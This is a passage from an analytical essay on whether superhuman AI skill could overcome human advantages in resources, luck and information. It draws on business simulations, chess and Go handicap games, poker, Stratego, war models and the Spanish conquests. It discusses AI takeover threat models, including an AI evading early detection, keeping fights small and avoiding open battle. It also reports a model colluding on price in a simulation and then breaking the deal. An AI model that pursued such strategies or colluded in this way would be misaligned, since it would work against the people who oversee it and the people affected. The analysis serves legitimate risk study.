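| Five other models | −$115,000 to −$435,000 | 0% to 37.5% |

The differences between models are large, so ability still matters over 500 days. Better management did not always hurt rivals. When Astra replaced the program, the seven other firms ended up $350,000 better off in total, apparently because they cut their spending by more than they lost in sales, though they ended up $221,000 worse off when Sol replaced it. These figures are averages over only three versions of the market, and Qwen's small profit turned into a loss in some repeat runs.

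In a third simulation, *MiniCorp* (2026), AI agents running an online shop kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early results, though they had been given explicit long-term guidance. This kind of patience is part of a chief executive's job.

### Few humans to compare with

CEO-Bench and CEO Arena compare models with programs and with each other, so they can't show whether AI would beat a human chief executive. The few comparisons with people are weak. In the original Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business from the company Andon Labs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more on average than the human baseline, but that baseline was one person playing once. systems-analysis.ru's *Vending-Bench and Project Vend* notes that all the models' results varied widely, and that some runs failed after a model misunderstood the state of its business.

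In a 2024 experiment with far more human players, described in the *Harvard Business Review*, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues had 344 people, including students and bank executives, run a simulated car company, and gave the same job to GPT-4o. The AI did better on nearly every measure, but the simulation's board fired it sooner than it fired the two best students. GPT-4o had optimised for normal conditions and coped badly with sudden shocks such as a pandemic. The result fits Barak and Edelman's view that surprises reduce the value of optimisation, though GPT-4o is now a very old model.

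The second version of the vending test lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. dvmblog (2026) describes this as what a "good" human operator could make, but no human has earned it. In a competitive version, where rivals hold down profits, Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors in that version and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

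Real shops are a better test, because nobody designed the customers. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because the AI sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the project grew into AI-run stores and cafés within about a year. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a comparison with human managers of similar shops would be more convincing. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months* adds that the systems hire staff and manage supplies without a human decision-maker. But most of a café's mistakes show up in the week's takings, so success there is weak evidence of skill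 at ten-year plans.

### The argument four years on

Barak and Edelman were right that AI would advance fastest on work that a computer or an expert can check. Their general point about uncertainty still holds, since no AI has shown that it can predict politics or business years ahead.

Their view of training has held up less well. In 2022, they wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings. It has since driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, and the sweet spot has moved from minutes to more than a day. They also doubted that sensible boards would blindly trust an AI chief executive. That has held for large companies, but AI already manages some small businesses.

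Nobody has yet run the contest central to Barak and Edelman's argument, between people with short-term AI and an AI with long-term goals. CEO Arena could host a version of it. Half the firms would have experienced human managers who could ask an AI for analysis, code and forecasts, and the other half would be run entirely by the same AI. If the two groups earned about the same over many simulated years, that would be the first direct evidence for the argument. If the all-AI firms earned far more, step 6 would be very hard to defend, at least for business. As with forecasting teams, the test would need safeguards against human managers simply copying the AI.

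Even a clear win for the human-led firms would not show that people could win short conflicts. The takeover plans Barak and Edelman consider would take years, because they involve founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. An attack on computer networks might take days, and hacking is among the skills in which they expect AI to surpass people. They answer that defenders would also have short-term AI, and could use it to prove that important software has no exploitable flaws. Whether that works depends much more on how quickly defenders can secure their systems than on long-range strategy.

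## How far does superior skill carry against chance, hidden information and greater resources?

Unlike long-range strategy, games have a clear winner and can be repeated enough times to separate skill from luck. In some games, machines have been much better than any person for years. Their results against people show how large a disadvantage in pieces, luck or information superior skill can overcome.

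### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 200 points below an opponent should score 24 percent, and one rated 400 points below should score 9 percent. In Stafford's figures, Carlsen at his peak was about 700 points below the best programs, so he would expect to score under 2 percent against them (1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 1 in 57).

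The answer depends heavily on which ratings one uses, because people and programs are rated in separate pools. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Carlsen first among humans in December, at 2804, and Pohl (2026), who runs a rating list for programs, gives the latest release of Stockfish 3905. With these ratings, the Elo formula would give Carlsen 0.2 percent of the points against Stockfish. But Pohl fixes Stockfish at 3905 and measures the other programs against it. He calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because programs have no realistic human rating.

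The best chess programs now seldom beat each other. Even when Pohl starts their games from openings chosen to prevent draws, 63 percent end in draws. A program stronger than Stockfish may therefore get only slightly better results, though nobody has solved chess. In checkers, a human had already come close to the best possible results. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the champion Marion Tinsley lost only seven games in a 45-year career, two of them to the program Chinook. Researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw, so even a perfect opponent would probably have drawn most of its games against Tinsley.

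### Playing without a queen

An even game between a person and a top program is too one-sided to reveal much. Handicap games, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces, are more informative. They are the closest thing to a measurement of how far intelligence can make up for having fewer resources.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against Stockfish 14 with an estimated rating of only 1100. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost just one game in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed another 30 games to get a win. The missing rook made so little difference because a rook starts in the corner and usually matters late in the game. By the time titotal's extra rook came into play, Stockfish had won back most of the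 material.

However, Stockfish had never trained for such games. It looks for the best move against an opponent as strong as itself, and against such an opponent every move loses when it is missing a queen. Volunteers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, specifically for handicap play. In a post on Lichess, a chess website, experienced players, some with over 30 years of competitive play, describe losing one fast game after another to Leela even though it started without its queen.

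Grandmasters have struggled too. Restrepo's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* quotes a report that Leela started without a queen and beat Jaan Ehlvest, once fifth in the world, 3–1 at three minutes a game. Ehlvest thought he had moved too fast. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Nakamura drew the match in which Leela started without a queen, which was played at an even faster pace, but lost 14–2 when it started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook.

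Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for any strong titled player who could score better than even over 30 fast games. Leela started without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Jeffery Xiong, among the world's best at fast chess, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which gave people many chances to make a mistake.

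People do much better against a chess engine when they have time to think. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), 19 strong players had 90 minutes each, while Leela moved at its usual fast pace. In the 31 games it played without a rook, against opponents with an average rating of 2166, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. By comparison with Leela's results in fast games against top grandmasters, the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans.

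The post also estimates how good a person has to be for an even match:

| Leela plays without | Pace | Human rating for an even match |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Slow | About 2600 (strong grandmaster) |
| A rook | Slow | About 2400 (International Master) |
| Two knights | Slow | About 2000 (strong club player) |
| A queen | Fast | Close to International Master |

The two-knight figure is a guess based on only five games. The knight figure fits a slow match against grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Blass, in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes a score of 4–3 to Benjamin with one game left, so he could not lose the match. If slow play is also worth 600 points at queen odds, a club player rated about 1800 could score evenly against Leela when Leela starts without its queen. In slow games, then, superhuman skill stops making up for the handicap at about a rook against a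 master, and probably at about a queen against a good amateur.

Go allows finer handicaps, because the weaker player can start with any number of extra stones on the board. Before machines overtook them, top professionals commonly guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. One user of KataGo, a free Go program, estimates that on a home computer it can give the best humans that many stones and still win about half the games. KataGo isn't perfect, so if this is right, the professionals probably underestimated how many stones they would need.

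titotal concludes that enough resources will beat any amount of intelligence. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity. "It's somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm," titotal writes. A reader replied that a clever AI would not let anyone discover it early, which makes detection a contest of skill too. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side in the real world. Chess has none of these, and nobody knows whether humanity's advantage in resources would be worth a pawn or several queens.

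The handicap games show how easily people can misjudge the advantage they need. A player rated 1100 with an extra queen beat a program that had not trained for the handicap. In fast games against a program that had, a player with an extra queen needs a rating more than 1,000 points higher to break even. The faster pace accounts for some of that difference. Resources are also worth more to those who know how to use them. A grandmaster quoted by titotal estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

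### Luck, and how much each side can afford to lose

Chess has no dice, but in contests where luck matters, a small advantage takes many rounds to show. A side with a 52 percent chance of winning each round does only slightly better than a coin toss in a single round. Over 101 rounds, it wins a majority 66 percent of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, it wins 520 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 16, and it wins a majority about 89 percent of the time.

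A conflict that happens only once can still contain many rounds. If it consists of hundreds of separate engagements, luck averages out and the more skilful side should win. But if every engagement depends on the same unknown, such as whether a new weapon works, they count as one round.

Resources decide how many rounds a side can survive. Suppose an AI starts with a units and humans with h, the loser of each round pays the winner one unit, and they continue until one side has nothing. If the AI wins each round with probability p, its chance of taking everything is

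P = [1 − ((1−p)/p)^a] / [1 − ((1−p)/p)^(a+h)]

| AI's starting units (humans have 1,000) | AI wins 52% of rounds | AI wins 60% of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 33% |
| 10 | 55% | 98% |
| 50 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A slightly more skilful side can therefore defeat an opponent with 20 times its resources if it survives the first few rounds. This result depends on the stakes in each round being small. If the humans can make the AI risk everything it has in each round, an AI with 10 units and a 52 percent chance of winning each round has to win six times in a row to get ahead of them, which happens 2 percent of the time. The more skilful side does best by keeping each fight small until its resources have grown, so an opponent with more resources should try to force a decision early.

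### Poker, Stratego and negotiation

Hidden information adds a different difficulty, because a player who always makes the strongest-looking move gives away what it knows. If a poker player bets only with good cards, opponents soon learn to fold, so good play requires bluffing at unpredictable times.

In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm tested Pluribus, a program that had learned six-player poker by playing against copies of itself and that also searched ahead during each hand. Over 12 days and 10,000 hands, it played against five professionals at a time and won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand). The standard error was 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands, even after a statistical adjustment that removed much of the luck. With that adjustment, the typical swing from luck in a single hand was still about 50 times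 Pluribus's average gain per hand. Pluribus was better than the professionals, but someone watching for an hour could easily have missed it.

Poker involves little hidden information compared with many conflicts. A Texas hold'em player holds one of 1,326 possible hands, while a player in the board game Stratego secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. The Decoder reports that Pluribus's methods did not carry over to Stratego, where a game can last hundreds of moves. DeepMind's DeepNash won 42 of 50 online Stratego games against people in 2022 and reached the top three on a games website, but the best humans were still ahead of it.

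*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first system to overtake the best human Stratego players. It learned from scratch by playing against itself. One network proposes moves and another predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, Ataraxos generates many plausible versions of the hidden army, plays out its candidate moves against each, and adjusts its choice based on the results. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial efforts spent millions on computing.

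Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history. Niemeijer could use the games to look for weaknesses, and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 85 percent, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 300 points.

Close results among the best human players can mean that they are all about equally far from the best possible play, and this match showed that this was largely true of Stratego. A three-time runner-up at the world championship told Sokota and colleagues that margins between top players are razor thin because everyone has to take risks. Thin margins like these, in Stratego or any other human contest, are therefore weak evidence that the best competitors have little room to improve.

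The machine's advantage is smaller in *Generals.io*, an online strategy game in which both sides move at once and most of the map is hidden. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that after a week's training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The humans won 26 and 36 percent of these games, so either would have had a fair chance of winning a single decisive game.

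In StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information and an economy to build, DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten straight games against two professionals. One of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then beat a new version in a live match in January 2019, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* recounts. The new version had to move its view around the map as a person does, and MaNa kept drawing its army back and forth with small raids. Later that year, AlphaStar outranked 99.8 percent of active players while limited in how fast it could act, though that ranking doesn't show it could beat the world champion.

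Diplomacy comes closer to politics. Seven players negotiate in private, then move at the same time, and they can break their promises. In 2022, Meta tested Cicero, which combined a language model for writing messages with a planner that predicted what the other players would do. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once. A 2024 study by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero usually outplayed people through better tactics, but was worse than they were at deceiving and persuading. Language models have become much more persuasive since then, so Cicero is poor evidence of how well a current system would negotiate.

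### Dogfights and drone races

Physical contests add turbulence, imperfect sensors and machines that break. In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held a simulated dogfight in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulation gave the program the exact position of both aircraft, information no real fighter has. The program also took head-on shots that pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision.

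The move to real aircraft was slow. Between December 2022 and September 2023, a modified F-16 made 21 test flights under AI control, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its software during that time. It flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over. DARPA did not announce who won, so the flights show that an AI can dogfight safely, but not that it fights better than a person.

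AI-piloted drones have beaten human champions in races. In 2023, the University of Zurich's Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a tournament in Abu Dhabi against human finalists, reaching 95.8 km/h with a single camera, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*. ESA (2025) calls this the first win by an AI-piloted drone over human champions at an international competition.

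The next season, however, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an AI drone from the Technology Innovation Institute 5–4 in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). Kim often let the AI lead early and waited for it to make a mistake. A researcher on the losing team said that their drone, unlike Kim, could not recover after an error. Unfamiliar lighting could disrupt its camera, and turbulence from a nearby drone could disrupt its sensors. When four AI drones raced each other earlier that day, only one finished the course.

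A 5–4 result can't show which side was better. Still, *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, 2026) went too far in calling the 2025 win an overlooked "AlphaGo moment", after the program that overtook the best Go players in 2016. No human has regained the lead in Go in normal play, whereas Kim had beaten the AI a few weeks before the paper came out. Racing also tests only one part of combat, since nobody shoots at the drones or jams their signals.

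### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

The stronger player usually wins at Go, but there is an important exception. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly by any normal standard.

The attacker's method is simple enough for people to copy. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until too late to save it, a mistake that even an amateur can learn to avoid. Expert players who learned the method beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help.

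Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Training on examples of the trick.** KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, but a slightly retrained one won 92 percent of its games. The retraining took only 8 percent as much computing power as the defence.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The defended program beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A new attacker then won 81 percent of games, with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power.
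- **A different kind of neural network.** It fell for the same trick.

Having the program examine more positions per move helped but did not solve the problem. One attacker still won 42 percent of games against the version that had been through nine rounds, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move, about a thousand times what it needs to play at a superhuman level. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the program was left with a weakness because it had practised only against itself and so never faced an opponent that exploited it.

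An AI could therefore be far better than people on average and still lose to a simple plan it has never encountered. But finding the plan that beat KataGo took an enormous number of practice games against a copy that did not learn from its losses. Niemeijer played only 20 games against Ataraxos and found no reliable weakness. People could search for such weaknesses before a conflict if they had a copy of the AI to practise on, as its developers would. An AI could also search for people's blind spots, and retraining a program may be easier than changing a society's habits.

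### What games leave out

A game has fixed rules. Leela can't recruit new pieces, bribe its opponent or refuse to play until its position improves, and its opponent can't switch it off. Real conflicts allow all of these, so a clever weaker side and a frightened stronger side both have options that handicap matches don't measure.

Games also have clear scores, and programs can practise them almost without limit. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs more than 40 million frames of *Generals.io* a second on one graphics processor. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for other problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", but nobody has an accurate simulator of a war, an alliance or a panicking government. Generals can't rehearse a real war thousands of times either, but a machine would lack the method that made most of these programs superhuman.

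An AI's advantage should therefore be largest in the parts of a conflict where it can practise under realistic conditions. Finding flaws in software is the clearest case, because an attacker with a copy of the program can test every attempt on it without alerting the victim.

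## Do human limits in war argue against superhuman skill in war?

War has no fixed rules and offers few chances to practice, so people who doubt that a machine could be far better at it than humans usually argue from history. Hannibal and Napoleon are on most lists of the most skilled commanders, yet both eventually lost their wars. The doubters conclude that intelligence matters little in war and that a machine would gain little from having more of it.

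A second argument is that war is too complicated for people to understand, so it would be too complicated for any mind. In August 1914, for example, many European leaders expected the war to last months, but it lasted four years. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar claim about society in general, that a superintelligence trying to steer civilisation would face "the same irreducible uncertainties that limit human planners".

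### The missing premise about the ceiling

Suppose two commanders differ in ability by one standard deviation, in wars where luck, numbers, terrain and everything else vary three times as much as ability does. The abler one wins 63 percent of the time, so history would include many brilliant commanders who lost. Now suppose one commander is ten standard deviations better than the other. If ability keeps helping at the same rate, the better commander wins 99.96 percent of the time. If a lead beyond three standard deviations adds nothing, the better commander wins 84 percent of the time. The human record would look much the same in both cases, because human commanders rarely differ by more than three standard deviations.

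The defeats of clever commanders are therefore evidence against superhuman skill in war only if more ability stops helping soon above the human range. Able commanders also tend to face other able commanders, and one of them has to lose. This is the same range restriction that can hide the value of intelligence among chief executives.

The argument from confusion works only if people misjudge wars because the necessary information doesn't exist, rather than because they use it badly. That is doubtful for 1914. In 1898 the Polish banker Ivan Bloch published a study of modern firepower, predicting that soldiers would dig in, attacks would fail and the war would drag on until economies broke. He worked largely from information that the general staffs also had. Bloch was wrong to hope that the prospect of such a war would make war impossible, and among many forecasters, somebody will be right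 by luck. But his reasoning was sound, and most generals ignored it.

More recent evidence supports this. According to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the superforecasters outperformed professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. The questions included whether Russian forces would enter Kharkiv and whether North Korea would launch a new missile. If amateurs could do better without those reports, the professionals' failures are evidence that better forecasting is possible, at least on questions a few months ahead.

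### Friction, deception and opponents who adapt

The best case for a low ceiling on skill in war comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War* appeared in 1832. He wrote that "everything in war is simple, but the simplest thing is difficult". Orders arrive late, men are tired, and guns get stuck in mud. These small difficulties, which he called *friction*, add up until an army does far less than its plan required. He also thought chance plays a larger part in war than in any other human activity, and compared war to a game of cards.

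Clausewitz thought that a commander who has to act on doubtful reports needs an exceptional intellect to find the truth in them. Friction limits what a mind can achieve with a given army, but some minds are still better than others at allowing for it.

Supplies limit every commander too. Charles Minard's chart of Napoleon's invasion of Russia shows 422,000 men entering the country in 1812 and 100,000 reaching Moscow. Hunger, disease and desertion destroyed much of the army before winter, and no commander, however brilliant, could have fed it on the march. But a better strategist might have decided not to invade. Armand de Caulaincourt, Napoleon's former ambassador to Russia, had warned him about the distances and the climate.

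Deception is harder to overcome by thinking, because the enemy supplies the evidence. In 1944 the Allies persuaded German commanders that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Britain controlled virtually all of the German agents in the country. If three independent agents are each right four times in five, and all of them name Calais rather than Normandy, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of Calais. But their agreement is worthless as evidence if one British officer writes all three reports. A more intelligent reader would suspect this sooner, but would still need an independent source to confirm it. Intelligence also helps the deceiver, and AI has already overtaken skilled people at persuasion.

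Opponents also learn, so a new trick gives an advantage only until the other side finds an answer. In July 1943, British bombers blinded German radar over Hamburg by dropping strips of foil, and within weeks German fighters were relying more on methods that didn't need the same radar. If finding an answer takes six weeks, a side that invents a new trick every twelve weeks has an advantage half the time, while a side that invents one every week always has about six unanswered. Adaptation therefore limits the value of any single trick, but the side that adapts faster still has an advantage.

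Recent combat experience can matter more than an army's size. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone regiment ‘decimates’ 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team* reports a war game in which drones destroyed American armoured vehicles so quickly that the organisers had to keep bringing them back. The Ukrainians had learned their methods in a real war, and neither a peacetime army nor an AI can easily get that kind of practice.

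### How much skill makes up for numbers?

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote down a simple model of attrition. Side A has A fighters, each of whom puts a enemies out of action per minute, and side B has B fighters who each put b out of action. Then

change in A per minute = −bB

change in B per minute = −aA

The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, because its rate of change is 2aA × (−bB) − 2bB × (−aA), which is zero. The two sides are evenly matched when aA² = bB². If B = 3A, then a = 9b, so a force outnumbered three to one needs nine times the individual effectiveness of its opponent to fight to a draw. The disadvantage is squared because the smaller side has fewer people shooting and each of them faces more fire.

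| Effectiveness of each of the 1,000 (the 3,000 = 1) | Who wins | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 3,000 | 2,828 |
| 4 | The 3,000 | 2,236 |
| 9 | Neither | 0 |
| 16 | The 1,000 | 661 |

An AI with 1,000 armed robots facing an army of a million would need each robot to be a million times as effective as a soldier to match that army in open battle. No plausible superiority in aim or tactics is that large, so the AI could win, if at all, only by avoiding open battle.

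The law also shows how a good commander can offset the enemy's larger numbers. If the 3,000 arrive in three separate groups of 1,000, the smaller side needs only three times the individual effectiveness to fight to a draw. If they arrive in nine equal groups, it needs no advantage. Planning, deception and timing can make the enemy fight piecemeal, which can help as much as a ninefold improvement in weapons.

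These results depend on the strong assumptions that everyone on each side can hit anyone on the other, that survivors shift their fire at once to new targets, that effectiveness never changes, and that nobody retreats, surrenders or receives reinforcements. When fighters can only meet one to one, as in a narrow pass, a different version of the law applies, and a side outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness to match its opponent.

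The square law fits real land battles poorly. Johnson (1990), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, reports that the law has mostly failed when analysts compared it with historical data. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests since the 1970s, none of which could establish the law, and adds that Lanchester himself didn't think it applied to ground combat. One of those tests, Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), added air sorties and data from the whole campaign but still found that neither version of Lanchester's law fitted the data.

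Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain why earlier researchers had disagreed about which version of the equations was best. Many versions fit about equally well, none of the basic ones fits particularly well, and no law that holds fighters' effectiveness constant fits very well. We would expect this if terrain, supply, surprise and command keep changing how effective each fighter is. The ninefold figure is useful as a warning about open battle between similar forces, but not for predicting a war.

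### Evidence that ability pays

War, like poker, depends heavily on luck, but Kahneman and Klein point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the best moves still reliably improve the chance of success. If they are right, the argument from confusion fails, because skill can help a player who cannot foresee the outcome.

Their conditions for learning such skill also suggest that generals have not learned all there is to know. A poker professional plays hundreds of thousands of hands and sees the result of each within minutes. A general may command in one or two wars, and historians may argue for decades about which decisions mattered. Armies also struggle to spot talent. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that his assessments had almost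 no predictive value.

Aptitude tests offer data on more ordinary military work. The US military tests recruits' mathematical and verbal ability and ranks their scores as percentiles of young Americans. In a 1992 study for the RAND Corporation, John Winkler, Judith Fernandez and Michael Polich asked soldiers who had just finished communications training to find faults in their equipment.

| Percentile on the aptitude test | Share who passed |
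|---|---|
| 93–99 | 97% |
| 65–92 | 78% |
| 50–64 | 60% |
| 31–49 | 43% |
| 10–30 | 25% |

In a 1986 study of American tank crews, Scribner and colleagues found that replacing a gunner from the lowest of these bands with one from the middle band improved the crew's firing score by about a third. In a 1992 RAND study of Patriot air-defence operators, moving up one band helped at least as much as another year of experience.

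These are large effects, but they concern enlisted soldiers doing technical tasks outside combat. The Army's Project A, which tested about 4,000 soldiers in nine jobs during the 1980s, found that general mental ability was less strongly related to leadership than to technical skill. Its correlation was 0.63 with technical skill and 0.31 with supervisors' ratings of effort and leadership, so it accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in the first and 10 percent in the second.

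The top group passed the fault-finding test 97 percent of the time, so a superintelligence could do better by three percentage points at most. If intelligence far above the human level is worth a lot in war, the gains must come from harder tasks that the aptitude studies didn't test, such as planning an operation with hundreds of interdependent parts.

### What the Spanish conquests show

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Mexica (Aztec) capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used these cases and the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean to argue that a small group with moderate advantages in technology and experience can take over a far larger society. If so, an AI might not need overwhelming superiority to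 take over either.

*Local allies* supplied most of the manpower in Mexico. About 900 Spaniards fought in the final siege alongside tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Mexica, so roughly one attacker in a hundred was Spanish. In June 1520, when Cortés had far fewer allies in the city, the Mexica had driven him out and killed hundreds of his men. In Peru, peoples such as the Cañari and the Huanca helped the Spaniards against the Incas.

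*Disease* weakened the Aztecs and the Incas in different ways. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after the Aztecs had expelled Cortés and before he besieged the city. It killed the new ruler, Cuitláhuac, and a large part of the population, though it also struck Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies. In Peru, an epidemic that was probably smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s. Two of his sons then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived.

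*Weapons* mattered most in small encounters. Steel swords, armour and horses let a few dozen Spaniards survive against hundreds of opponents. When Pizarro's men captured Atahualpa, they killed a great many of his attendants without losing a man, but the attendants carried few weapons or none. Pizarro also had the advantage of knowing how Cortés had gained control by seizing the Mexica ruler, which Atahualpa had never heard about.

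Historians can't divide the credit into percentages, because each factor depended on the others. Steel and horses made the Spaniards more attractive allies, and without allies they would have been too few to take advantage of the disruption that disease caused.

We have no reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered, so these cases don't measure the value of intelligence. They show that a tiny force can win if it has unfamiliar weapons, knowledge that its opponents lack, and divisions to exploit. An estimate of an AI's chances based only on Cortés and Pizarro also leaves out the expeditions that failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led some 300 men into Florida with the same kinds of weapons and horses, and only four of them reached Spanish Mexico.

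### AI on the planning staff

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in which software and human staff answered the same battle-planning problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second trial, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. But some of the AI plans would not have worked. Their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and a tired officer would find these harder to catch than absurd ones.

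The machines did much better in the third trial. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the Air Force judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans that people made. The tools took less than a minute, and people took about 19 minutes. If an operation needs three valid plans, nobody checks them, and errors are independent, the best tool would get all three right 91 percent of the time, and the human staff 11 percent.

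The experiment put the human planners at a disadvantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, says the organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training and put everyone under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents, and the best tools retained material that people forgot. The developers of the top-scoring tool had also spent time converting every spreadsheet and text into a form it could use. Its 97 percent was the best score among several tools, but it is compared with a typical human result.

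Even so, forgetting a briefing under stress is a human limit that matters in real wars, so the trial is fair evidence that there is room to outperform people at this one task. It is weak evidence about command, because writing possible plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process, people had to add weather by hand, and judges scored the plans without any enemy trying to defeat them.

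Speed can matter little in a real operation if the data or the strategy is wrong. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, describes the bombing of Iran that began in February 2026, in which an AI platform helped to choose targets. American and Israeli aircraft hit about 500 targets a day, which leaves less than three minutes per target. On the first day, a strike killed 150 people at an elementary school, 120 of them children. Arquilla reports that the blame fell on data from before the school opened, which nobody had checked against recent satellite images. He considers the campaign a strategic failure, like earlier attempts to win by bombing. His essay is an opinion piece and doesn't show that the campaign would have gone better without AI, but choosing targets faster can't make up for a plan in which hitting them doesn't achieve the war's aim.

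### AI in a simulated nuclear crisis

A crisis depends more on reading the opponent than on scheduling aircraft. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulator occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one. The table shows each model's wins against the other two, and the last column also includes games in which a model played itself.

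| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

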